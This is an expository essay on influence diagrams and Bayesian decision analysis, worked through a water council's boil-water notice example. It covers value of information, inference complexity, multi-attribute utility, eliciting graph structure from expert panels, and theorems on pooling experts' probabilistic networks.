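A test can be useful even if its result alone provides no evidence about the question at hand. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a made-up diagnostic task with several groups of tests, only one of which is informative in any given case. A "context" test identifies the informative group. Its result is independent of the disease, so a one-step analysis gives it a value of zero, but the doctor can use it to choose the next test.

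An exact analysis treats each order for a test as a decision. Suppose, for illustration, that the tests are separate, as in Graph A, and that each costs 1.5 on the utility scale. The council first decides whether to order Test 1 (D1), sees the result, decides whether to order Test 2 (D2), sees that result, and finally decides about the notice (D3). A test that nobody orders has the result "none". Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (2013), in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*, give a general formula for such sequences, which here becomes

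max_D1 Σ_T1 max_D2 Σ_T2 max_D3 Σ_C P(T1, T2, C | D1, D2) × U(C, D1, D2, D3)

The calculation starts at the right-hand end, with the last decision:

- **The notice.** After two positive results the council should issue one, for −50. After any other results it should not.
- **The second test.** If the first was positive, stopping there gives −33.3. A second test has a 0.433 chance of being positive and leading to a notice. If it is negative, the probability of contamination drops to 0.059. The average is −25, or −26.5 with the cost of the test, so the council should order it. If the first test was negative, no second result could justify a notice, and the council should stop.
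- **The first test.** It costs 1.5, and it leads to −26.5 with probability 0.27 and to −1.4 with probability 0.73. The total is −9.655, slightly better than the −10 without any tests.

Ordering both tests at once would cost 3, which is more than the 2.25 they are worth. If the council waits for the first result before deciding whether to order the second test, it pays for the second only 27% of the time, and the average cost falls to 1.9.

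The order of operations matters when computing expected utilities because sums alternate with maximisations, and the two cannot be swapped. An ordinary probability calculation has only sums, which can be done in any order. If the council maximised before summing over C, it would be choosing as though it already knew the state of the water, and without any tests it would calculate an expected utility of −5 instead of −10. *Order-of-Magnitude Influence Diagrams* (2012) uses the term "legal elimination ordering" for an order that respects the sequence of decisions and observations.

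### Why the cost grows with treewidth

To eliminate a variable, a program multiplies all the tables that contain it, so the amount of computation depends on how many other variables are in those tables. Suppose V and F are kept in Graph A and the program eliminates C first. C shares a table with each of the other five variables, so the product covers all six and has 2⁶ = 64 entries. If the program instead eliminates the two tests and rain first, no table covers more than C, F and V, so the largest has eight entries.

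The width of an elimination order is the number of variables in its largest table, minus one. These two orders have widths of 5 and 2. The treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any order, and it is 2 for both experts' graphs. With yes-or-no quantities, the largest table at width w has 2^(w+1) entries, which is over two billion at a width of 30. *Bucket Elimination* (2013) proves that the time needed for an influence diagram is at most proportional to the number of variables multiplied by an exponential function of the width. The number of variables therefore matters much less than how they are connected. A chain of a thousand yes-or-no quantities has a treewidth of 1 and never needs a table with more than four entries.

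A junction tree stores this work so that a program can reuse it for many questions. It groups the variables into clusters, one for each of the larger tables, and links the clusters so that any variable in two of them is also in every cluster between them. Graph A has the clusters {R, C}, {C, T1}, {C, T2} and {C, F, V}. Graph B puts both tests in one cluster with C. Before passing its table to a neighbour, each cluster sums out the variables that the neighbour does not contain. In Graph A, after two positive tests, {R, C} supplies the pair (0.1, 0.9) for contaminated and clean water, each test supplies (0.9, 0.2), and {C, F, V} supplies (1, 1). Their product is (0.081, 0.036), as before. Jensen and colleagues extended the method to influence diagrams by arranging the tree so that the sums and maximisations happen in a legal order.

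Finding the best elimination order is NP-hard, and so is exact inference in general. A fast method for every network would also give a fast method for many other problems, including puzzles and scheduling tasks for which nobody knows one. Exact inference is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Each true-or-false unknown in the puzzle becomes a node with probability one half of being true, and each condition becomes a node that is true exactly when the unknowns satisfy it. A chain of additional nodes then checks whether all the conditions hold. The last node has a probability above zero of being true if and only if the puzzle has a solution. These results concern the worst case, and many practical networks have a small treewidth.

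Computing the value of information is harder still. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) studies networks with one cause and many effects that are independent given that cause, like the first expert's tests. The probability of the cause is easy to find in these networks, but the paper proves that computing the value of a set of observations is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, because n tests have 2ⁿ possible combinations of results and the best option may differ between them. Choosing which observations to make is even harder in slightly more general networks. The paper also gives efficient exact methods for chains, such as the readings of one temperature sensor over time.

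### When exact calculation takes too long

One solution is to estimate the probability by simulation. A program can draw 1,000 imaginary days from the tables of Graph A and keep those on which both tests are positive. About 117 days will remain, and the water will be contaminated on about 81 of them, which gives a probability of about 0.69. With so few days, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.04, but that is accurate enough because the council only needs to know whether the probability is above 0.5. The program discards every day that doesn't match the evidence, so the method becomes very slow when the evidence is improbable.

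*A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (2013) makes such techniques available for decisions. It converts an influence diagram into an ordinary Bayesian network, so that any Bayesian network algorithm, exact or approximate, can rank the options. Dittmer and Jensen, who credit the technique to Cooper, explain that it rescales the utilities to run from 0 to 1 and treats each as the probability that an imaginary yes-or-no node is "yes". For the council, clean water without a notice becomes 1, a notice becomes 0.5 and unprotected contamination becomes 0. After two positive tests in Graph A, the probability of a "yes" is 0.5 with a notice and 0.308 without one, which gives the same ranking as before.

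The methods above assume that the decision-maker remembers every earlier observation and decision. Another approach is to drop that assumption. A council that looked at all of its last 20 yes-or-no results would need a policy with 1,048,576 rows, but only four rows if it looked at just the last two. A limited-memory influence diagram allows earlier results to be forgotten, because each decision can use only the information that has an arrow into it. It also suits organisations in which different people make the decisions and do not tell one another everything.

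Solving backwards no longer works in general. A common substitute starts with some set of policies and improves one decision at a time until no single change helps. Terho and colleagues say that Hugin, a commercial program, does this by default and may miss the best solution. For example, suppose two offices each control one of the council's tests, at a cost of 1, and neither knows what the other is doing. If both start with "don't test", a change by either one lowers the expected utility from −10 to −11, so the search stops, even though changing both at once would raise it to −9.75.

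Terho and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the diagram as an optimisation problem for a general-purpose solver, which can find the best policies overall. They compared their version with an earlier one built on junction trees, using a turbine inspection and repair problem with nine uncertain quantities and two decisions. With three possible values for each quantity, the earlier version solved all 50 random examples, in 42 seconds on average. With four values it solved ten of them within an hour, and with five it ran out of memory. The new version solved every example with up to six values, taking about 19 minutes on average at six. On an oil-drilling problem, it found a solution with seven optional tests but ran out of memory with eight. Junction trees still work very well for problems that repeat the same pattern over time.

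These limits affect what a group can put in its model. Analysts usually divide continuous quantities, such as the concentration of bacteria, into a few ranges. Terho and colleagues warn that if the solver is slow, analysts may have to use coarser ranges than they would like, which would make the recommendation somewhat worse.

### Outcomes with several parts

So far, the council has assumed that a notice protects everybody, so illness (a cost of 100) and the disruption from a notice (50) never occur together. If the notice instead comes too late in 30% of contaminations, the council also needs a cost for both together.

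The simplest way to combine the two costs is to add them, which gives 150. After two positive tests in Graph A, the expected cost of a notice is then 50 + 100 × 0.692 × 0.3 = 70.8. This is more than the 69.2 for no notice, so the council should not issue one. But the members may feel that an outbreak would shut most businesses anyway, so that a notice would add only 10 to the cost of illness. The combined cost is then 110, the expected cost of a notice is 62.5, and the council should issue one. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, so the decision changes only because the members no longer assume that the harms add up.

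A pair of coin tosses can test this assumption. The first toss brings either both harms or neither. The second brings either illness alone or disruption alone. Each harm has a probability of one half in both tosses, so people whose costs simply add up should be indifferent between them. The members above would prefer the first toss, with an average cost of 55 against 75. Their costs follow the formula

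cost = 100 × illness + 50 × disruption − 40 × illness × disruption

where each harm is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The last term is the interaction between the two.

With more attributes and finer scales, analysts choose between a few standard forms. The additive form is a weighted sum of one utility function per attribute, u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ. It requires people to pass the coin-toss test. A weaker condition is utility independence, which says that someone's preferences between gambles on one attribute do not change with the level of the others. If it holds for every attribute, the utility is multilinear: a weighted sum that may also include products of the separate utilities, with a weight for each combination. If it holds for every group of attributes as well, the utility is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative form needs only one extra constant, K, for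 all the interactions:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ)

Building a utility function from sums and products can greatly reduce how many numbers people must supply. Bielza and colleagues describe a diagram for treating jaundice in newborns whose full utility function would need 5,400 numbers, far too many to ask doctors and parents for. An additive utility also simplifies the calculation, because the expected total depends only on the probability of each harm separately. With an interaction term, the council also needs the probability that both harms occur together. Bielza and colleagues advise using sums and products only after checking that the corresponding independence conditions hold.

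*Directed Expected Utility Networks* (Leonelli and Smith, 2017) describes a project where the check failed, involving a system to help British local authorities compare policies on household food poverty. An initial study had assumed an additive utility for simplicity, but discussions with the people involved showed that this was far from ideal. How much they valued a given level of educational attainment sometimes depended on the level of health, and how they valued costs depended on both.

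A directed expected utility network shows such dependence with dashed arrows. A dashed arrow from health to education means that the utility of education may depend on health, while solid arrows have their usual meaning. If there is no dashed arrow from one attribute to another, the utility of the second does not depend on the first once the rest are fixed. The dashed arrows must not run against the direction of the solid ones, but if they do, an analyst can often fix the conflict by reversing some solid arrows and adding others. The calculation then works backwards through the attributes, as in an ordinary influence diagram, but it multiplies utility terms where the standard method adds them. The number of terms doubles with each attribute, so the food project's four attributes (education, health, social cohesion and cost) produce 16 terms.

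With plausible illustrative values, extending free school meals to more pupils scored 0.29, making no change scored 0.21 and cutting eligibility scored 0.19. Leonelli and Smith did not compare this ranking with the one from an additive utility, so their case shows that the assumption of additivity was wrong, but not that it would have led to a worse policy.

Some people will not put illness and disruption on a single scale. *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (2012) gives each outcome a list of utilities, one for each objective, and discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In Graph A, after two positive tests, a notice that protects everybody makes disruption certain and prevents all illness. Without a notice, there is no disruption, but the probability of illness is 0.692. Each option is better on one objective, so the method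 keeps both and the members still have to choose.

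## What experts must agree on, and how agreement is reached

The calculations above took one version or the other of the council's graph as given. Before any calculation, someone must draw up a graph from what the experts know, and the experts must accept it. They may never have thought of their knowledge as nodes and arrows. In larger problems, the experts sit on separate panels and cannot check one another's work, so they must also agree on what they share before each panel starts on its own part.

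### From concerns to arrows

The work starts with the outcomes that matter to the decision-makers and moves back to their causes. Each outcome must pass the clarity test, which requires a definition precise enough that anyone who looked up the value afterwards would get the same answer. *Eliciting Probabilistic Judgements for Integrating Decision Support Systems*, by Barons, Wright and Smith, illustrates the test with their work on British food poverty. The number of people whose diet is poor over the coming year fails, but the number whom a named hospital treats in a given year for conditions that mention malnutrition passes. The council's "contaminated" fails because it sets no threshold, while "more than ten coliform bacteria per 100 millilitres at the reservoir outlet at nine on Monday morning" would pass. Without such a definition, two experts can argue about an arrow when they have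 different variables in mind.

The facilitator then asks what someone would need to know to forecast each outcome. The answers form a second level of variables, which must also pass the clarity test. Asking the same question about these variables gives a third level. In the food project, health depends partly on the price of a basket of food, the price on the supply of fruit, the supply on the number of pollinating insects, and their number on the weather. The group stops when the remaining inputs are known or too remote to affect how the options rank. Barons and colleagues advise going one level deeper than necessary before stopping, and they often accept a plain estimate for the most distant quantities.

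The available options also affect the choice of variables. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (Wilkerson and Smith, 2018) discusses advocates who want to reduce food insecurity in American neighbourhoods. A single node for all government benefits is enough if policy makers might raise every benefit together, but free school meals need their own node if policy makers might change only those.

Next, the group lists the variables so that causes come before effects. Sometimes no such order exists because the causes form a loop. The draft graph led from money to food insecurity to ill health, but one of the advocates pointed out that illness also leaves people with less money for food. Splitting each variable by year usually removes such a loop, because this year's illness can then reduce next year's income.

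The group goes down the list of variables. For each one, the facilitator asks which earlier variables would help to predict it, and whether any others would still help once those were known. For Test 2, the facilitator asks the council's experts, "If you already knew whether the water was contaminated, would the result of Test 1 change your prediction?" The first expert says no and the second says yes. Both give reasons that concern the sample bottles, so the group needs to telephone the laboratory to settle the question.

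Someone then draws the arrows. Six variables require five such questions, one for each variable after the first, though each question covers several variables at once. Asking about every pair would require 15 questions. With twenty variables, the totals are 19 and 190. Burgman, Layman and French report in *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* that people find pairwise questioning burdensome and that it produces maps with many more links than people draw freehand.

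Experts tend to think about the arrows they have drawn, but the network's claims are in the missing arrows, so the facilitator has to state those claims to them in ordinary language. Wilkerson and Smith show this with an example about school breakfasts, simplified from real meetings. The first draft had arrows from breakfast participation to absenteeism and to test scores, but none between absenteeism and test scores. The facilitator asked the experts to imagine a school where few pupils eat breakfast, and whether also knowing its absentee rate would help them predict its test scores. The experts realised that pupils who miss lessons do worse in exams, and they added an arrow from absenteeism to test scores.

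Wilkerson and Smith find such claims with a method that gives the same answers as tracing paths. To check whether X is irrelevant to Y once Z is known, we keep only these variables and their ancestors, the nodes from which a path of arrows leads to them. We then link any two parents of the same child, ignore the arrowheads and delete Z. If nothing still connects X and Y, X is irrelevant. To check whether rain is irrelevant to the virus once clinic visits are known, we keep R, C, F and V, link C to F because both are parents of V, and delete V. Rain is still connected to the virus through contamination, so the facilitator can ask the experts whether, after a rise in visits, dry weather would make them suspect the virus more. If they find the idea absurd, something in the graph is probably wrong.

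The group repeats these steps until its members are satisfied that the graph is fit for the decision, which decision analysts call "requisite". Even then, some arrows may remain in dispute. Barons and colleagues advise a group that disagrees strongly about an arrow to include it at first and look for evidence later, and to leave out an arrow that everybody thinks is weak. Researchers disagree about whether absenteeism and disciplinary referrals are linked, but in the school example Wilkerson and Smith omit that arrow for the time being. Including it is safer, since an extra arrow still allows for the two being unrelated.

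For the council, this rule gives Graph B. The two experts will still fill in the table for Test 2 differently, but they now disagree about four numbers, which somebody at the laboratory may be able to supply.

### Interviews, meetings and Delphi

A facilitator can ask experts these questions in individual interviews, in a meeting or through a Delphi process, in which the experts answer alone, see the others' anonymous answers and revise their own.

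Barons and colleagues used interviews for the part of their model that covers bees and other pollinating insects. Academics drew a first draft of the graph and revised it after a literature search. One of the team then interviewed beekeepers, queen breeders, honey producers, government staff and others, some of whom marked changes on the graph themselves. The interviews added the beekeeper's skill and the direct effect of weather on the insects. In an interview, people can speak without worrying about what colleagues will think, but the interviewer has to merge their answers. Barons and colleagues found no incompatible opinions, so they describe the graph as a consensus. This consensus is weaker than one tested by argument, because the interviews gave the experts no chance to challenge one another.

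When experts meet, the facilitator's job, according to Burgman and colleagues, is to make them consider other explanations and share what they know. One or two members may dominate, and dissenting views may disappear. A workshop on Australian forest fires reduced this risk by splitting the participants into groups, each of which drew its own map of causes. One group built its map around moisture and another around microclimate. The organisers thought that a main benefit was being able to compare the maps. They also merged 13 of them into one diagram by keeping the themes and links that appeared most often. Burgman and colleagues point out that the merged diagram linked every pair of themes except climate and fire. Because a graph with nearly all its possible links rules out almost nothing, the diagram had lost most of the claims in the separate maps.

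A Delphi process keeps the first answers independent and hides who gave them, so a senior person's graph gets no extra weight. In a version for Bayesian networks by Nicholson and colleagues, participants first draw their graphs alone. With a moderator's help, they then agree on the variables and arrows, fill in the probability tables and write a joint report. The extra rounds take time, and anonymity can make it harder to ask whoever drew an arrow what they meant.

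Many projects mix the methods. After the interviews about pollinators, Barons and colleagues brought eleven experts together to supply probabilities for 16 combinations of conditions. Each expert wrote down the lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate, saw everyone's figures without names, discussed them and then answered again in private. Although the structure was supposed to be finished, the experts also changed the definition of a "supportive environment" from at least one hectare of open flowers to at least 15% semi-natural land, which researchers in their field measure more routinely.

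Experts who work alone can also go wrong, as an exercise with data from the Chernobyl nuclear accident shows. Thirteen European research groups received the same information about the fallout, the soil and local diets, and estimated, without consulting one another, how much radioactive caesium people had in their bodies. Burgman and colleagues present two of the groups' results for 1989. One group's forecast was nearly perfect, but the other's was mostly too low because the group had wrongly assumed that farmers would till the soil. This forecast was about right at the top of the range, but only because the group had also overestimated how much people differ, and the two errors cancelled out there. Checking only the highest readings would therefore not have revealed the mistake about tilling, though the groups might have found it by discussing their forecasts with each other.

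Burgman and colleagues suggest independent first drafts followed by structured discussion, but they say that research has yet to establish good practice.

### When the account does not fit a Bayesian network

In what Wilkerson and Smith call customised elicitation, the facilitator listens to how the experts describe a process and then picks a type of graph to match. A Bayesian network is a natural choice if the experts talk about quantities that depend on one another, but it may be a poor one if they tell a story in which one event makes the next possible or prevents it.

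Applying for food benefits in the United States is a story of this kind. A household decides whether to make a regular application, an expedited one or none. The office accepts the application, rejects it or sends it back for revision. If the application succeeds, the household receives a payment card, which may or may not work. The experts also distinguish regular, elderly and immigrant households. To use a Bayesian network with four nodes, they would have to give the probability that the office accepts an application from a household that never applied. Absurd questions like this distract the experts from sensible ones.

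An event tree avoids them. Each path through the tree is one way things can turn out, and the path of a household that does not apply ends there. If the paths of rejected and returned applications end as well, the tree has 27 paths, while the four variables have 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations of values.

A chain event graph is a compressed event tree. The analyst gives two points in the tree the same colour if the next step has the same probabilities at both, and merges them if all the possible later steps and their probabilities are the same. What happens after a merged point does not depend on how a household got there. For example, if all accepted regular applications lead to one point, the type of household does not affect whether the card then works. The type can still affect whether a household applies at all. Elderly people often think the payment is too small for the trouble, and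 immigrants may fear consequences for relatives without papers.

The graph can also show an independence that holds only in some circumstances. For example, the type of household might be irrelevant to the verdict on regular applications but not on expedited ones. In a Bayesian network, that distinction would appear only in the numbers in a probability table.

The council had a small version of this problem when its tests were optional and its diagram needed the artificial value "none". One such value does little harm, but needing many of them is a good reason to use a tree. Trees get large, though, which is partly why decision analysts switched to influence diagrams.

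The right kind of graph depends on how the experts describe the problem. In a programme that delivers summer meals to children, vendors supply sponsors and sponsors supply sites. If the total number of meals is fixed, the numbers for all sponsors but one determine the last, so a graph without arrows between sponsors would wrongly imply that their numbers are independent. Wilkerson and Smith therefore model the routes that meals take from vendor to site instead of the number that each organisation holds. For another part of the programme, the experts described how publicity, transport and attendance rise and fall together from day to day. Wilkerson and Smith model this part with linked time series, in which each arrow stands for a regression coefficient that can change over the summer.

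### What many panels have to agree on

Two people can discuss all six nodes of the council's network. A larger version of the problem would need meteorologists for the rain, engineers for the reservoir, laboratory staff for the tests and doctors for the virus and the clinic. Nobody could vouch for every number, and each group would keep revising its own. In *Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems*, Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015) therefore propose that each panel of experts keep its own model and pass on only the summaries that the decision requires, rejecting a single model with one owner. A central system combines these summaries as if they were the beliefs of a single imaginary decision-maker, the "supraBayesian". The theory grew out of work on nuclear emergencies and food poverty.

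Before the panels supply any numbers, everyone involved has to agree on three things:

- **Policy consensus:** which options the system will compare, including rules such as "issue a notice only if both tests are positive".
- **Utility consensus:** which outcomes count and what form the utility function takes, for example whether the costs add up. The exact weights can remain open.
- **Structural consensus:** which variables describe the process, and which of them depend on which others.

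Smith and colleagues call the set of these agreements the common knowledge class. Everyone accepts them, knows that the others accept them, knows that the others know this, and so on.

The class contains no probabilities, and there are several reasons to agree on it before eliciting any. People can discuss irrelevance in ordinary language, without training in statistics. Wilkerson and Smith add that experts are typically much surer of their views about structure than of their numbers, and that eliciting probabilities takes too long for a group to do it for the wrong graph. Numbers also go out of date with each new study, while the structure can stay the same. These reasons come from experience, and the one about experts being surer of structure fails for the council, whose experts accept every number in the table but disagree about an arrow. The most compelling reason is logical, since the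 panels do not know which numbers to supply until they agree on a structure.

Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2017), in *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making*, also require everyone to agree on who is expert about what. Each panel must be willing to adopt another panel's beliefs about that panel's subject. This could resolve the council's dispute. Both tests belong to the laboratory, so the two experts could accept Graph B and let the laboratory staff fill in the table for Test 2. If the technicians drew separate samples, the staff will fill it in so that the first result makes no difference, and the council should issue the notice. This works only because the disputed arrow lies within one panel's domain. If the experts disagreed about whether rain affects the accuracy of the tests, they would have to settle that before the meteorologists and the laboratory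 could work separately.

### When each panel can work alone

A system is adequate if the panels' reports, together with the common knowledge class, determine a single expected utility for every option. A system can be inadequate even when all the reports are correct. Suppose the engineers report only that the water is contaminated on 10% of days, and the laboratory reports only that both tests come back positive on 11.7% of days, which are the correct figures in Graph A. Both tests might come back positive on every contaminated day or on none, so the probability of contamination after two positive tests could be anything from 0 to 0.1 / 0.117 = 0.85, and the council cannot tell whether it is above 0.5. The laboratory has to report how often the tests come back positive in contaminated water and in clean water, and it will know to do this only if the panels have agreed on the graph beforehand.

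Averages may also give too little information. Leonelli and Smith, in *Using Graphical Models and Multi-attribute Utility Theory for Probabilistic Uncertainty Handling*, warn that a system can badly misjudge the options if its parts pass on only their expected values. For example, suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 0.4 probability that it has a bad batch of chemicals. If the batch is bad, each test on clean water has a 0.5 chance of coming back positive. If it is good, clean water never tests positive. The average rate of false positives is still 0.2, but the probability that two tests on clean water both come back positive is the average of the squared rate, which is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 instead of 0.04. In Graph A, after two positive tests, clean water then gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while contaminated water still gets 0.081. The probability of contamination is 0.081 / 0.171 = 0.47, and the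 council should not issue a notice. If the laboratory had reported only the average of 0.2, the council would have issued one.

The next condition is panel independence. Each panel is uncertain about its own numbers, and learning one panel's true numbers must not change what we believe about another's. Smith and colleagues use an example in which one panel judges how likely a food is to be poisonous and another how likely quality controls are to miss it. The public is exposed only if both happen. Suppose each panel thinks that its probability is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chances, so that both report an average of 0.5. If the two uncertainties are independent, the probability of exposure is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But both probabilities may depend on whether the supplier is competent, so that they are always both 0.2 or both 0.8. Then the expected product is

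0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.02 + 0.32 = 0.34

If withdrawing the food costs 30 and exposing the public costs 100, the decision-makers should withdraw it when the expected product is 0.34 but not when it is 0.25. In general, the expected product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities vary together and is 0.09 here. Neither panel can supply the covariance, because it depends on both quantities. In their slides *Structuring Probabilistic Judgments for Integrating Decision Support Systems*, Smith, Barons and Leonelli (2015) construct joint beliefs that match both panels' reports exactly but give a different expected product than independence would.

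The natural remedy is to make the supplier's competence a separate variable. Once its value is known, each panel has a definite number and the two can work separately again. Barons and colleagues recommend the same for flooding, which can disrupt both food production and distribution. A separate module, perhaps run by meteorologists, should forecast floods for both panels.

Panels that start out independent can lose their independence when data arrive. To prevent this, the likelihood, which is the probability of the data for given values of the panels' numbers, must be separable. If θ₁, θ₂, …, θₘ are the numbers of the m panels and x is the data, this means that

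l(θ₁, θ₂, …, θₘ | x) = l₁(θ₁ | x) × l₂(θ₂ | x) × … × lₘ(θₘ | x)

where each factor involves only one panel's numbers. Complete records have this property in a Bayesian network. If the council's files show the weather, the state of the water and both test results for many past days, the meteorologists can count the wet days, the engineers can count how many of those had contaminated water, and the laboratory can count the positive tests in contaminated and in clean water. Each panel updates its own table and can ignore the others.

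Incomplete records can destroy it. In one of Smith and colleagues' examples, the only data are that 5 foods out of 100 poisoned somebody. With θ₁ for the probability that a food is poisonous and θ₂ for the probability that the controls miss it, the likelihood is proportional to

(θ₁θ₂)⁵ × (1 − θ₁θ₂)⁹⁵

which no one can split into a factor for each panel. The data suggest that the product is about 0.05. If half of all foods are poisonous, the controls must miss about one in ten of them, and if a tenth are poisonous, the controls must miss about half. Anything that the first panel learns from now on should therefore change the second panel's beliefs as well. The council would have the same problem with old clinic records that showed a rise in visits but neither the state of the water nor the presence of the virus.

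Smith and colleagues bring these requirements together in a theorem. It covers any adequate system for which everyone accepts four conditions:

- The system admits only evidence that all the panels share and evidence that each panel has about its own subject.
- Once a panel's own numbers are known, its evidence tells us nothing about the other panels' numbers.
- No panel holds evidence that another panel would still want for its own numbers.
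- The shared evidence leaves the panels' numbers independent of one another.

The supraBayesian can then adopt every panel's beliefs without contradiction, and each panel can work out its own beliefs separately. The proof uses only the rules of irrelevance, so the result also holds for some non-probabilistic ways of reasoning. By a second theorem, the system keeps these properties if and only if all new data have a separable likelihood.

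Smith and colleagues propose a protocol, similar to the rules for reviews of medical trials, for deciding which evidence to admit to the system so that the theorems still apply. In the example, the protocol would exclude the count of 5 in 100, the only direct evidence of how often the public is exposed, though panels could still use the count to check the system's forecasts. Another option is to match the panels to the available data, here by making one panel responsible for both poisoning and controls. Smith and colleagues also mention approximate methods, for which they had only preliminary results.

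Delegation is easier if everyone agrees that the arrows represent causes. If the council considers disinfecting the reservoir, only the table for contamination changes, so the engineers revise their numbers and the other panels keep theirs. Panels can also learn from experiments. The laboratory can add bacteria to clean water and count the positive tests, because how the bacteria got there should not affect the test.

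### What a consensus is worth

Experts can meet all of these conditions and still agree on a false structure. People with the same training can share a mistake, as the oil companies did for years with their bidding model. Agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently, but a group that talks until everyone agrees loses some of that independence.

Another of Smith and colleagues' examples, about a sample of 100 foods, shows how a shared mistake can escape every panel. The counts are in their slides, which use them for a different story, about a queen who may catch a virus and react badly to it. For the foods, they read:

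| | Controls would catch poison | Controls would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Food is safe | 5 | 45 |
| Food is poisonous | 45 | 5 |

The first panel sees only that 50 of the 100 foods are poisonous, and the second sees only that the controls would fail for 50. Each reports 0.5, so the system calculates a probability of exposure of 0.25. The full table shows that only 5 foods were both poisonous and missed, perhaps because inspectors concentrate on the riskiest foods. Smith and colleagues present this as a failure of panels that update separately. But their example also assumes that poisoning and control failures are independent once the two rates are known. Under that assumption, somebody who saw the whole table would also calculate 0.25, and would get 0.05 only by dropping the assumption. The error is therefore in the structure everybody had agreed on, and neither panel could have found it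 in its own data.

Smith and colleagues call the general problem challenging. They suggest comparing the system's forecasts with what happens after each policy takes effect. This could work for policies on food poverty, where there is time to revise the structure, but they concede it would be very difficult during a nuclear emergency. A group can also keep several rival models, as Burgman and colleagues recommend for exploring disagreements. They accept, though, that decision-makers may need some kind of consensus when the models favour different options.

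The slides include the choice of panels in the common knowledge, so the people who agree on the structure also agree on who will supply the numbers. In the food project, the panels largely mirrored those that government bodies and other organisations had already set up. This saves time, but the model may also omit whatever those bodies overlook. Burgman and colleagues give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. British modellers advised the government to shield vulnerable people, but their models did not reflect how care homes work or the risk from agency staff. One of the modellers later said that plenty of people could have told them this if they had asked. More than 20,000 people died in care homes, although nobody can say how many of those deaths a better model would have prevented. For Burgman and colleagues, an expert is anyone who is interested in the problem, understands the questions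 and has relevant knowledge, which would include a care-home manager.

The theory offers little help when one panel disputes another's domain. If two panels supply probabilities for the same variable, those probabilities may differ. For one type of graph in which neighbouring panels share variables, Smith and colleagues suggest giving one panel precedence and ignoring what the others say about those variables. This restores coherence but does not show that the right panel was given precedence. Panels that agree to share a variable can instead use a formula to pool their opinions. Barons and colleagues make cooperation a precondition. They observe that many decision-making bodies, especially in public health, work more like a court of law, with advocates for and against each policy. They say a system of this kind can at best support one side's argument in that setting.

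Smith and colleagues answer such doubts by appealing to an outside auditor. They do not expect the system to contain everything the experts believe. Even if a panel finds an unpublished study of radiation and cancer convincing, the system should leave it out until other scientists accept it. This produces a cautious position that all the panels can defend and that serves as a starting point for discussion. Each panel must be able to explain its numbers and produce the evidence on request. Smith and colleagues also cite research which found that decision-makers reject even accurate advice from a system if it comes without reasons.

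This answers the charge that the system hides its judgments. If somebody questioned the boil-water notice, the council could show which panel supplied each number, and the laboratory could produce its record of how many samples the technicians took. It answers the worry about truth less well, because an auditor who shares the experts' assumptions will find the same structure plausible. An auditor who asked to see the table of 100 foods would find the mistake only if somebody had kept the two panels' records together.

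## Theorems on merging the networks of experts who disagree

If each variable belongs to a single panel, nobody has to combine rival opinions. Often, though, several experts know about the same variables, and each could supply a complete network. A decision-maker who wants one expected utility per option must then merge the networks. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, a paper from 1999, showed that experts who agree on the graph may still have no reasonable joint opinion that fits it. The obvious method of agreeing on a graph and averaging the experts' probabilities within it can therefore fail.

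### How averaging destroys an independence

Suppose two economists each think that events A and B are independent. One gives both events a probability of 0.5. The other gives A 0.8 and B 0.6. Multiplying gives each economist's probabilities for the four possible combinations, and the last column averages them:

| | First economist | Second economist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.365 |
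| A only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.285 |
| B only | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.185 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.165 |

(The paper misprints the 0.285 as 0.41.) The last column is a linear pool, the weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities for each combination. The weights here are equal. The pool gives A a probability of 0.65 and B a probability of 0.55. If A and B were independent, both would happen with probability 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575, but the pool gives 0.365. A network for the pooled opinion therefore needs an arrow between A and B, although both economists would leave it out.

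The dependence arises because A is evidence about the economists. If A happens, the second economist looks like the better forecaster, and she also gives B the higher probability. Her weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 / 1.3 = 0.62, which raises the probability of B from 0.55 to 0.56. This update makes sense if the weights are probabilities that each economist is right, but it is harder to defend if they are only a compromise between two people who both deny that A and B are connected. The effect is small here, but the same arithmetic raised 0.25 to 0.34 in the example of the poisonous food.

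Other formulas do no better. Pennock and Wellman proved that no way of pooling opinions can meet all four of these conditions:

- **Independence:** if every expert holds that two variables in the graph are independent, they are independent in the pooled opinion.
- **State-by-state pooling:** apart from a final rescaling to make the total 1, the pooled probability of a state (a full combination of values) depends only on the experts' probabilities for that state.
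- **Unanimity:** if all the experts have identical opinions, the pooled opinion is the same.
- **No dictator:** the pooled opinion does not always copy one particular expert.

The proof adds a third event, D, which splits the case "neither A nor B" into two parts with probabilities x and y. Whether A and B are independent depends on x + y, not on how it is split, so the experts can shift probability between the two parts and still agree that A and B are independent. The shift does not change the probabilities of the other states. If A and B are to remain independent in the pooled opinion, the pooled probabilities of the other three combinations of A and B determine that of "neither", so the pooled total for the two parts cannot change either. The only formulas with this property are weighted sums of the experts' probabilities plus a constant. Unanimity makes the constant zero, which leaves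 the linear pool, and that fails for the two economists unless one of them has all the weight.

The proof requires the third event, because with only two yes-or-no variables the logarithmic pool described below meets all four conditions. It also requires unanimity, because a formula that gave every state the same probability, whatever the experts believed, would meet the other three.

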